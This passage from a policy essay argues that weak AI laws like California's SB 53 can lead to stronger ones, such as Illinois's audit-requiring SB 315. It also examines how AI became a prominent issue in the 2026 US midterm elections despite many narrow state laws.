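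The 1990 reform of the Clean Air Act's rule on toxic pollutants and Norway's 1963 revision of its housemaid act also followed weak or unworkable laws. These examples don't show how often a weak law is followed by a stronger one. We remember the Act of 1957 because of what came after it, but we would be unlikely to hear of a weak law that ended all interest in its subject. Some of the stronger laws also came long after the weak ones, which may have delayed them.

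Illinois has the clearest case of strengthening among AI laws. Its frontier law, SB 315, follows the transparency requirements of California and New York but also requires audits by outside experts from 2028, according to Engine. California's legislators had removed audits from SB 53 to get it passed. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed the Illinois one, and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set the standard for the country.

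SB 53 seems to have helped Illinois pass a stronger law by giving it a tested text to add to and making the additions look small. The improvement is limited, because Illinois also copied SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. This kind of improvement also depends on states being free to go further than one another, which a federal bar on such laws would prevent.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

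Narrow AI laws do not appear to have satisfied the public. By November 2026, legislators had passed a federal law on intimate deepfakes and well over a hundred state measures on AI, yet AI became a newly prominent issue in that month's congressional elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

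Chatbots provide the strongest evidence of these issues, because several states had already passed laws to protect children from them and candidates still found it worthwhile to promise more. Jobs and electricity bills are weaker evidence, because hardly any of the narrow laws dealt with them. Based on the experiments on nudges, we would expect a law on deepfakes to leave people just as worried about their jobs.

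Campaign issues are also a rough measure of what voters want. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly while groups favouring safety rules did well. It concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

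Concern might have been even greater without the narrow laws, and the elections don't disprove this. The attack on Hugging Face and the rapid progress in AI capabilities that year could each have outweighed some reassurance from the laws. But any calming effect the laws had was too small to keep AI out of the campaign.
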